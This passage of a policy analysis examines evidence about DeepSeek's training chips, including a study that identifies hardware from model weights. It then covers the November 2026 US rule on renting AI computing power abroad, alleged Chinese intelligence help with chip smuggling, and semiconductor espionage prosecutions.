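The result is also little help in working out which chips DeepSeek used or how many it had. The calculation comes out the same for H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China, because they do arithmetic at the same speed as H800s. Ten thousand chips could have done the work in 11 days. DeepSeek could also have used ten times as many chip-hours on failed runs without leaving any trace in the finished model.

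### The Blackwell allegations

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, alleged in its April 2025 report *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek had extracted capabilities from American models and trained on restricted Nvidia chips. DeepSeek may have bought some chips legally that are restricted today, since Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023.

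Later allegations concerned Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never had permission to sell to China. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand of them. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) gives the number as 2,000 to 2,300 and reports the allegation that datacentres in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, which smugglers then took apart and shipped to China labelled as other goods.

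Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and called the idea "far-fetched", but promised to pursue any tip. PhoneArena also wrote, without giving a source, that DeepSeek denied using Blackwell chips and said it was training on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C.

A senior Trump administration official went further on 23 February 2026, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official said the chips were probably at DeepSeek's datacentre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the chips before releasing the model. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not reply.

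The government published no image, serial number or document to support the claim. It may have had good intelligence, but outsiders can't rule out that the official was partly repeating the press reports from December. Satellite images would do little to check the claim. At around 1,000 watts per chip, doubled to allow for the rest of the site, 2,300 Blackwells would need about 5 megawatts. That is half the size at which Clymer's classifier reliably recognised datacentres, and DeepSeek could also have put the chips in a corner of a much larger building.

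### Traces in the model files

DeepSeek released two V4 models in April 2026, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. Seven months later, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published the first technical evidence about the chips used to train them. Kasanmascheff describes the method in detail in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

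Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. It generates them from a starting number, called a seed, and divides the work among the chip's processing units, so the number of units determines where each value ends up. In DePue's simplified example, one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while one of 40 workers fills 1, 41 and 81. Hopper chips have 132 units, B200s and B300s have 148, and GB200s and GB300s have 152.

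Training changes most of these numbers but leaves a few unchanged, such as the rows for symbols that never occur in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values, then tried the best candidates on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows from V4-Flash exactly, while an H100 reproduced none. For V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and a B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian summary of the study.

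A search that large will produce some good matches by luck. DePue calculated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above chance, and the weakest of his six main results was 49 standard deviations above. The other four models came from the Chinese developers Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer each time.

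An AMD chip with some of its units switched off can produce the same layout as a Blackwell. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash using 377 values on which Nvidia and AMD chips disagree. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not rule out AMD for V4-Pro, but he thought it very unlikely because someone would have had to configure a whole cluster in an odd way.

The study has had only limited checking. Soha's Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) says DePue credited senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic with confirming the results but did not name them. As of 14 November, his public files did not include the V4-Pro data, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

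Even if the findings are right, they concern only the machine that produced the starting values. DeepSeek could have generated those values on a rented server in an afternoon and trained the model on other hardware. According to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the study says that its findings "do not establish where the chips were located", how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. NDTV Profit's *The Mystery Of 445 Rows* adds that no published evidence connects the machine to Megaspeed.

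The result for V3 is similarly limited because H800s, H100s and H200s all leave the same fingerprint, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. The surviving values are consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s, but they would be the same if it had used smuggled H100s.

The official's claim about the type of chip now has some support, but nobody has published evidence for the claim about Inner Mongolia.

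### How many chips V4 needed

DePue also estimated the chip-hours needed for the V4 runs from model size and training data. Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026) gives the training data as 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro and 32 trillion for V4-Flash, each more than twice the amount for V3. Assuming 35 per cent utilisation, DePue thought V4-Flash would need 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells for six to eight weeks, or between 1 and 2 million chip-hours. For V4-Pro he estimated 3,000 chips for two to three months, or about 4.3 to 6.5 million chip-hours.

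DePue's range for V4-Flash is 250 to 4,500 chips, so the central figure is only a rough guide. His estimate for V4-Pro is not far from the 2,000 to 2,300 chips in the December 2025 reports, and 2,300 chips could have done the same work in about 30 per cent more time. But this only weakly corroborates the reports, because he assumed that DeepSeek trained on Blackwells and could have made the numbers fit a smaller or larger cluster by changing the length of the run.

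DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), contains a possible clue about which chips it used. V3 limited how many servers each token's calculations could be spread over, which reduced traffic on the slow links between them, but V4 drops this limit. That would make sense if DeepSeek used GB200 or GB300 chips, the ones that match V4-Pro's fingerprint, because their racks commonly connect 72 chips with fast links. However, DeepSeek also redesigned how it divides work among chips, which may have made the limit unnecessary on older hardware too.

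### Why chip counts are a poor guide to capability

Suppose an agency learned that DeepSeek had exactly 3,000 Blackwells. It would still struggle to predict how good the company's next model would be.

Efficiency gains are one reason. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the rate Egan gives, a developer in April 2026 could have matched V3 with a quarter of the original chips, or about 500 H800s running for the same two months. An analyst who used V3 to judge what 3,000 chips could do would therefore underestimate them. Improvements in running models have a similar effect. According to Kili Technology, V4 needs about a tenth of the working memory that V3.2 needed for long texts, so the same chips can serve more users.

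Copying from other models weakens the link further. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one. The official who made the Blackwell claim also said that DeepSeek had probably distilled models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar allegations. If so, some of the computing behind DeepSeek's abilities was done in American datacentres, and counts of Chinese chips don't include it. The extent of the copying is unknown, and it could have contributed a lot or very little to the final model.

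DeepSeek also distils its own models. Kili Technology says DeepSeek merged ten specialist "teacher" models into V4. The standard calculation for V4 leaves out the computing power used to train those teachers.

An agency that tracked only Nvidia chips would miss Chinese-made ones, although these seem to be used mainly for inference (running a finished model). Epoch AI (2026) studied 1,604 Chinese AI job postings and concluded that developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for training large models from scratch. TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs at a new datacentre in Inner Mongolia and currently has no plan to train models on them.

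That order would take half of the 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. It would greatly increase the number of people DeepSeek could serve, and it could free Nvidia chips for training, but adding all 160,000 chips to DeepSeek's training capacity would greatly overstate that capacity. The data centre planned for these chips is probably not the site the official had in mind. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* puts it at Ulanqab, with partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028.

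Rented chips cause the opposite error, because a developer can train on hardware that never enters its country. The House Select Committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its Qwen models in Southeast Asian datacentres and that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was getting about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. DeepSeek may have trained V4 this way too. Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that the Blackwells could have been offshore, so the fingerprint would not then be evidence of smuggling. Renting them abroad was still legal at the time.

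Chip counts are a better guide to how widely a company can offer its models, because serving millions of people takes far more than the few thousand good chips that can be enough to train a strong model. In mid-2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, which beat some American models in tests, and a few days later acknowledged user feedback that the model was very slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that DeepSeek delayed a model to avoid the same problem.

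### Evidence that could narrow the range

Published weights are useful to an agency because it can download them without access to the developer's buildings or staff. But not all developers release their weights, and the weights do not always contain a fingerprint. DePue found no fingerprint in DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have removed it, as the official predicted, or may just have used different software. Now that the method is public, any developer can evade it by generating the starting values on another kind of chip.

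Developers' own disclosures provide little of the missing information. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing AI models, checked the 4,000 most downloaded models and found little information about training hardware. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was the only notable laboratory it could record as using Huawei's Ascend chips.

A cloud company's bills would show whether DeepSeek rented thousands of Blackwells in the months before April 2026, and for how long. If it did not, smuggling would become more likely, and serial numbers from the servers in Inner Mongolia could show who first bought them. American AI companies could search their logs for large numbers of systematic queries from linked accounts, which would help show how much DeepSeek copied, although the accounts may carry false names.

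The best records are probably DeepSeek's own. Large clusters log every job, including the chips it used, how long it ran and whether it failed. An agency with that log could separate the final training run from the experiments and see how many of DeepSeek's chips were serving users. It would need a source inside the company or access to its network to get the log.

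## The November 2026 rule on renting computing power abroad

A cloud company's records might show whether DeepSeek rented chips abroad, but until November 2026 companies that sold AI chips to foreign datacentres had no clear duty to find out who the datacentres' customers were. BIS then issued an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect while the public can still comment. Since 19 November, sellers have had to ask foreign datacentres who rents their chips.

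### How a chip outside China serves a Chinese company

A developer in Beijing can upload its code and training data to a datacentre in Malaysia, run the job remotely and download the finished model. The distance hardly slows training. DeepSeek's V3, stored at 8 bits per parameter, is a file of about 671 gigabytes, which could be downloaded in an hour and a half at one gigabit per second.

None of this creates a customs record in China. The last entry in the shipping papers records the delivery to Malaysia, and that entry looks the same whether the tenant is a local bank or ByteDance. An inspector who visited later would find every server where the exporter said it would be.

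In October 2023 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS did not say whether that covered renting computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of datacentre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought a lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, but gave no breakdown.

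US officials had already tried other ways to monitor or restrict who rents computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have made some buyers in allied countries promise not to rent computing power to other countries, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

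BIS stopped enforcing that scheme in May 2025. It instead warned exporters to treat a cloud company that trained models for Chinese firms as a possible sign of weapons or military-intelligence work, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A year later BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences too, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). Renting computing power from another company still seemed to be allowed.

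### What sellers and datacentres have to find out

A seller now needs a licence to send AI chips to a datacentre anywhere outside the United States if it knows the datacentre gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides each application on its merits.

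"Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects the seller to find out how a datacentre's operator checks its own customers. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives BIS some influence over datacentres where it has no inspectors, because a Malaysian operator that wants Nvidia's next chips has a commercial reason to answer a supplier's questions, even if it would ignore a request from the US government.

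But the answers don't automatically reach BIS. A seller that finds no restricted customers can ship without applying for a licence, and it keeps its evidence on file until BIS asks for it. BIS therefore needs some other basis for choosing which of perhaps thousands of files to read.

A chip's use can also change after delivery. If a datacentre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company in amounts above the threshold, the operator needs permission from BIS, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that sellers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement. BIS would learn of the change only if the operator applied or someone else reported it.

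Datacentres that were already serving restricted companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that do not may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The applications could give BIS its first broad list of large Chinese rentals abroad. However, the list would include only operators that chose to apply, and those that do not expect to buy more American chips have little reason to do so.

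### How small the threshold is

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. National Law Review gives the equivalents for newer hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

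A site with 758 H100s would need just over 1 megawatt, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of the site's other power use. Satellite analysts can reliably recognise datacentres with around 10,000 H100s, about thirteen times as many. In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at sites above 10 megawatts, which is roughly ten times the new threshold and about the size that analysts can recognise from space.

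The threshold applies to the restricted customers' share of a datacentre, not the whole building, so better satellites could not show whether an operator has crossed it. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and rents 1 per cent of them to a Chinese company. Those 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence, but the building would look the same if the tenant were Japanese. An intelligence agency could tell the difference only from the contract, the payments, the job records or someone who has seen them.

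The threshold is low, but a developer could still train a large model without reaching it. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3. With 757 H100s, one short of the threshold, the same run would take about five months. TPP measures how much capacity a customer can use at once, not for how long, so a company could rent 757 H100s for a year and stay below the threshold while getting more than twice V3's chip-hours.

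### Linked datacentres and indirect customers

An operator could easily avoid a limit on each building by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. BIS therefore adds up the capacity at "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole, and it counts digital as well as physical links. If an operator rents 100 H100s to Chinese customers at each of ten linked sites, the total is again 15.8 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. If the sites run separately, BIS counts each one on its own, at 1.6 million TPP.

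Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to restricted customers from the rest. That may be a sensible way to comply, but BIS would then have to check a network's design, which shipping records and satellite images don't show, to know whether two datacentres count as one.

As the law firms describe it, BIS appears to add up the computing power that one datacentre or linked group provides to all its restricted customers, but not what one customer rents from different operators. A Chinese developer could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies, for a total of 3,500, without any operator exceeding the limit. If the developer connected the chips for one training run, BIS might argue that the sites were linked, but each operator would see only its own part.

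Sellers must make sure that the datacentre checks who directly and indirectly owns its customers. BIS included this requirement partly to stop companies from avoiding the rule through spin-offs. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule also applies to access through intermediaries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the example of a customer that is not itself restricted but trains or provides models for companies that are.

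A server maker might sell to a Malaysian datacentre, which rents to a Singapore cloud company, which rents to a software firm that trains a model for a client in Shenzhen. The server maker has to ask the datacentre about its customers, but the client in Shenzhen is two steps beyond those customers. Each company has a contract only with its neighbours and may regard its customer list as a trade secret. The rule covers this arrangement, but information about the client could be lost at any step.

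### Licences and monthly reports for five countries

BIS also requires a licence for almost any shipment of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. It chose these countries because it thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up with prohibited users. The requirement covers transfers within each country as well as imports, so a Malaysian company needs permission to sell servers containing them to another Malaysian company. A record of that resale would help an intelligence agency track the chips.

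Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that BIS gets monthly reports with detailed product information. Katten says the recipients file these reports, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Morrison Foerster say the suppliers do. If suppliers file them, BIS will learn what each supplier shipped, but not necessarily whether the recipient has installed it.

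The licence applications and monthly reports could give BIS a running count of new chips lawfully entering five countries. The count would omit smuggled chips and those delivered before 19 November. BIS could compare it with local records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that datacentres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a datacentre declared 5,000 chips but used enough power for 15,000, officials would have a reason to visit.

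Sellers may respond by building elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may impose import restrictions or stricter export rules for the whole country.

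Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. This is probably because BIS restored its older licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the Emirates, when it formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What BIS would still miss

The datacentre's checks depend heavily on documents from the customer. A Chinese developer could rent through a Singapore company whose registered owner holds the shares for someone else. Megaspeed got a Singaporean owner on paper while the same Chinese businesswoman kept running it, and a datacentre clerk checking the company register would have had little chance of noticing. Bank transfers are harder to disguise, since someone has to pay the rent. At $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year, a conspicuous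 sum for a new company with no revenue.

BIS's main sanction against a foreign datacentre is to cut off its future supplies. This is a serious threat to a company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. An operator that already has all the chips it needs, or that buys from smugglers, has much less to fear and could keep a Chinese tenant without telling anyone.

The rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company could apparently rent American chips in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under the rule, although the same rental in Malaysia would require one. Patel said in January 2025 that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. If such customers move their work to American datacentres, the records will at least be within reach of American investigators. But the new rule doesn't oblige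 anyone to collect those records, a gap that the January 2024 proposal was meant to fill.

BIS also has to rely on others to tell it what the rented chips are used for. It made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products, posts or videos for users, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement and the datacentre does no other computing for restricted companies. The exception doesn't cover systems that generate new content. ByteDance needs large recommender systems for its video apps and also develops chatbots, and the same servers could run both.

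The House Select Committee's figure for ByteDance in Malaysia is about 36,000 B200s, which comes to about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the threshold. ByteDance or its datacentres would need either a licence or a convincing case that the chips are used only to recommend videos. BIS could check that claim against the datacentre's job logs, but only if the operator handed them over. The press found this arrangement before anyone had a duty to report it. Nobody has a comparable list of the rentals of 1,000 or 2,000 chips that the new threshold was designed to catch.

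BIS therefore still needs other intelligence, both to choose whom to investigate and to check what companies tell it. For instance, an intercepted message about a rental could lead it to the right customer file. BIS can then send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for particular items or recipients. This lets BIS act on a specific suspicion, possibly without revealing the source.

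### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It used to advise that providing computing power "would not be subject to the EAR" (its export regulations) because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 law to access through cloud services. The bill had not become law by 18 November. Opponents of the rule can reasonably ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had this power.

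BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". In its view it is still regulating hardware, because it treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer of the chips. This argument seems fairly strong for new sales, since a government that can refuse an export can usually attach conditions to it. It is much weaker for an operator that lawfully bought its chips before November and has kept them in the same building since. WilmerHale adds that BIS has not identified the prohibition that a licence for such an operator would lift. BIS's support for the bill doesn't prove that it lacked the power, because agencies sometimes support legislation just to remove doubt.

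BIS also claims that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. On its reading, an export was already "for" a Chinese company if that company was going to use more than half of a datacentre's computing power. Earlier in November, Nvidia told datacentre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. This suggests that Nvidia was already using a similar test. An operator with a site of 10,000 H100s could pass that test with a Chinese share of 49 per cent, which would be more than six times the new limit.

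Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". These claims may also make it harder for BIS to collect information. BIS wants companies that broke the older rule to report themselves, but for a company that thought its rentals were legal, reporting them could now amount to a confession. Some companies will come forward because that seems safer than waiting for BIS to find out, while others will probably say nothing until a court has ruled on what the 2023 wording meant.

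In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's committee for coordinating security policy. Agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their regulations, and WilmerHale reads the phrase as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule at all. This fits Bessent's complaint that Commerce had resisted blacklisting Megaspeed. BIS still has to process the licences, read the monthly reports and investigate those who don't comply, so enforcement will depend heavily on how committed it is to a policy that others wrote.

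### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, set out its main objections to the AI Diffusion Rule in April 2025. SIA (2025) called the rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that it would put worldwide controls on mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. The new rule avoids much of this. It has no country quotas, and a datacentre with few or no restricted customers can still buy chips without a licence unless BIS requires one for the destination itself.

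The complaint about calibration still has some merit. The AI Diffusion Rule let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 advanced chips) a year without a licence. The new threshold is less than half of that, and WilmerHale expects more companies to reach it. The two numbers are not fully comparable, because the old one limited purchases by any customer and the new one limits access by restricted companies. A higher threshold would mean less paperwork, but it would also let a Chinese developer rent more chips from each operator before anyone had to tell BIS. Companies can argue for a higher threshold until the comment period closes on 19 January 2027. Jones Day's summary of 1 December mentions no changes to the rule since its publication.

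Another objection is that sellers have to vouch for a datacentre's tenants, whom they have never met. A server maker can look up the datacentre's owner but has no direct way to verify its tenants. BIS responds to this by requiring the datacentre to check its tenants and the seller to obtain the results. This is a reasonable division of work if the datacentre is honest, but if it isn't, the seller receives false results with proper paperwork, and BIS gets a file that seems to show no problem.

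The controls may also help Chinese chipmakers. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) quotes Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, who said the rule would raise Chinese AI companies' costs and slow their innovation, but that China's chipmakers now "have the whole Chinese market". Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said the switch to Chinese chips will take time because the chipmakers can't yet meet demand and Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia. If a developer replaces a rented B200 in Malaysia with a Huawei chip in China, the new chip will be weaker, but no American supplier will have a reason to ask who is using it.

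## China's Ministry of State Security and the chip supply chain

For at least two years, China's Ministry of State Security has reportedly helped Chinese buyers of restricted chips get past export licence requirements, the Entity List and sellers' own checks. Buckley and Barnes described the campaign in the *New York Times* in November 2026, relying on unnamed current and former security officials from Asia, the United States and Europe.

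According to these officials, the minister, Chen Yixin, created a team that reports directly to him. Its job is "counter-blockade" work, which means overcoming the export controls of the United States and its allies. The officials said the campaign includes helping Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into China. The team also gathers intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains.

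### What Chen has written and what officials allege

Chen has publicly confirmed the aim but not the methods. In a Communist Party journal in April 2026, he called for a deeper "struggle against blockades" and for progress on technologies that China can't get by "asking, buying or pleading". President Xi Jinping has used almost the same phrase since 2018 to argue that China must develop such technologies itself, so Chen's wording isn't necessarily an argument for theft. Buckley and Barnes quote no passage that mentions a special team or smuggling. In September Chen wrote about AI again, mainly as a threat to the party's hold on power, according to Mint.

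The claims about the team therefore rest entirely on anonymous officials. These officials come from several governments, which makes the claims more credible, but allied agencies share intelligence, so some of them may have been repeating the same original report. They did not name any company the team had helped or say how many chips it had obtained.

ANI's *Smear campaign against China* (2026) reports that on 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, dismissed "groundless speculation" about Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive. China also rejects accusations of espionage in general and says it is a victim of American spying. Its published denials do not specifically address the account of Chen's team.

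If the officials are right, estimates of chip smuggling may be too low. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on tax evasion, and smugglers who get cover companies and warnings from an intelligence service may be harder to catch than most tax evaders.

### What the ministry would want to know

The ministry needs much less information than an American agency trying to count the chips in China, which has to see most of the trade. A smuggler needs only one seller and one route that work, so the ministry would want to know which server makers ask the fewest questions, which documents satisfy them and which distributors are already under suspicion. Since the November rule, a copy of a seller's questionnaire for foreign datacentres would also help a front company prepare its answers.

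Advance knowledge of export rules would be just as useful to buyers who want to stockpile chips. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at the British intelligence service MI6, told Mint that Jensen Huang would have been a target because he was close to President Trump and could influence export policy.

The ministry also has reason to study weaknesses in China's own supply. High-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei's output, so a memory maker's production method could be more useful than a smuggled shipment. Permits and satellite images already show where many rival datacentres are. A spy could also find out which chips the owner has ordered, when they will arrive and how well the site is protected.

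US agencies mainly want to find and stop shipments, and US policy bars them from stealing trade secrets to help American companies. The ministry tries to stop shipments too. In July 2025 it said foreign intelligence agencies were colluding to smuggle rare earths, minerals used in chipmaking, out of China. Smugglers had allegedly labelled some as solder paste and hidden others in plastic mannequins, according to ABC News' *China pledges to crack down on illicit exports of rare earths*. Chinese officials then have to work out which export declarations are false, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does.

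### Espionage cases in court

Several people have faced trial for taking chip secrets, but the cases provide little evidence about the ministry:

| Victim | Defendant | Outcome | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Linwei Ding, software engineer | 12 months less a day; he is appealing | Alleged, but the judge found the evidence insufficient |
| TSMC | Former deputy manager | Indicted in July 2026 | Alleged, to China's military |
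| TSMC | Chen Li-ming and four others | Up to 10 years | None reported |
| Samsung | Two former employees who joined CXMT | Five years; six years and four months | None reported to an intelligence service |
| SK Hynix | Former employee | 18 months | None reported |
| Nanya | Former senior engineer | Indicted in August 2026 | None reported |
| ASML and NXP | Former employee | Three years | Alleged, to Russian intelligence |

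Ding took more than 2,000 pages about Google's TPUs and the systems that join thousands of chips into a supercomputer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that he had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and offered to help China build computing infrastructure.

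Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that prosecutors had not proved that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to the talent programme only in late 2023, so the application was probably much weaker evidence. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge still gave him a longer sentence than the standard range of zero to six months. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to Ding. Sanctions, like an Entity List entry, don't require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

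The strongest alleged link to the Chinese state involves the former TSMC deputy manager. Prosecutors say he copied 21 documents to impress Chinese investors while planning a chip materials company with Hong Kong-born Ding Xiaohu. Herald Business' *Taiwan prosecutors seek 7-year prison term for ex-TSMC employee* reports that Ding allegedly acted for a bureau of China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Ding died in detention in February, before a court could sentence him on separate espionage charges, so prosecutors may find it hard to establish whether the military also wanted the chip company. TSMC recovered all the documents.

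The longest sentence was for a leak to a Japanese company. Chen Li-ming, who had left TSMC for the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, obtained secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process from former colleagues. According to AP's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026), the judge said his main motive was to do better at his job. The court convicted him under the National Security Act, so a conviction under that law doesn't show that a hostile government was involved. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Supreme Court made two of the sentences final in July.

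The Samsung cases are the most relevant to the supply of AI chips. A Samsung engineer allegedly copied the production steps for 18-nanometre memory onto 12 pages of notes in 2016, and former colleagues used them at the Chinese memory maker CXMT. South Korean authorities said this helped China develop high-bandwidth memory, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). It is unclear how much the notes helped, since CXMT had years to improve on what it obtained.

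One of the two men in the table, Jeon, testified that CXMT's chief executive at the time had demanded Samsung's production recipes and threatened to report Korean staff who refused. This suggests pressure from the company's leadership, though Jeon had an incentive to cooperate. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal* reports that his testimony helped reduce his sentence from seven years to five. CXMT has state investors, but that doesn't show the government ordered the theft.

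The SK Hynix employee leaked image-sensor technology while looking for work at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit, according to Wang's *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (2026). The Nanya engineer allegedly filmed company information in the hope of getting a well-paid job in China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026). Neither would have needed a spy's encouragement. But Alex Joske, a consultant who studies Chinese intelligence, told Buckley and Barnes that the ministry readily uses business covers and people who don't know they are working for it. A court could therefore mistake a thief recruited that way for someone who was only seeking a job.

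LB.ua's *Глава розвідки Китаю обіцяє “потужний наступ” на шпигунів у країні* (2024) reports that Dutch military intelligence has said Chinese spies are interested in the Netherlands' chip industry. But one former ASML and NXP employee passed information to a contact in Russia. IO+'s *Industrial espionage* (2026) reports that prosecutors said he had also been in touch with Russia's FSB intelligence service.

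In a more serious American allegation about ASML, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in mid-2026 that one of its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the most advanced chips, might have reached China. No public evidence supports this. ASML replied that it knew the location of all 340 machines it had made, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*. Some industry experts thought it more plausible that components had reached China.

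### The Gladstone report on American datacentres

In 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, published a report on how Chinese spies might attack American datacentres. The brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris wrote it after a year of research. They visited one datacentre with former special forces members who specialised in cyberespionage, and interviewed security officials, datacentre operators and AI researchers. TIME saw a redacted version before publication.

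The Harrises concluded that all the leading AI datacentres were vulnerable to theft and sabotage. Their sources described the theft of intellectual property from a large American company's AI datacentre, and another attack that could have shut a site down for months. The brothers also claimed that a $20,000 attack could disable a $2 billion datacentre for six months to a year.

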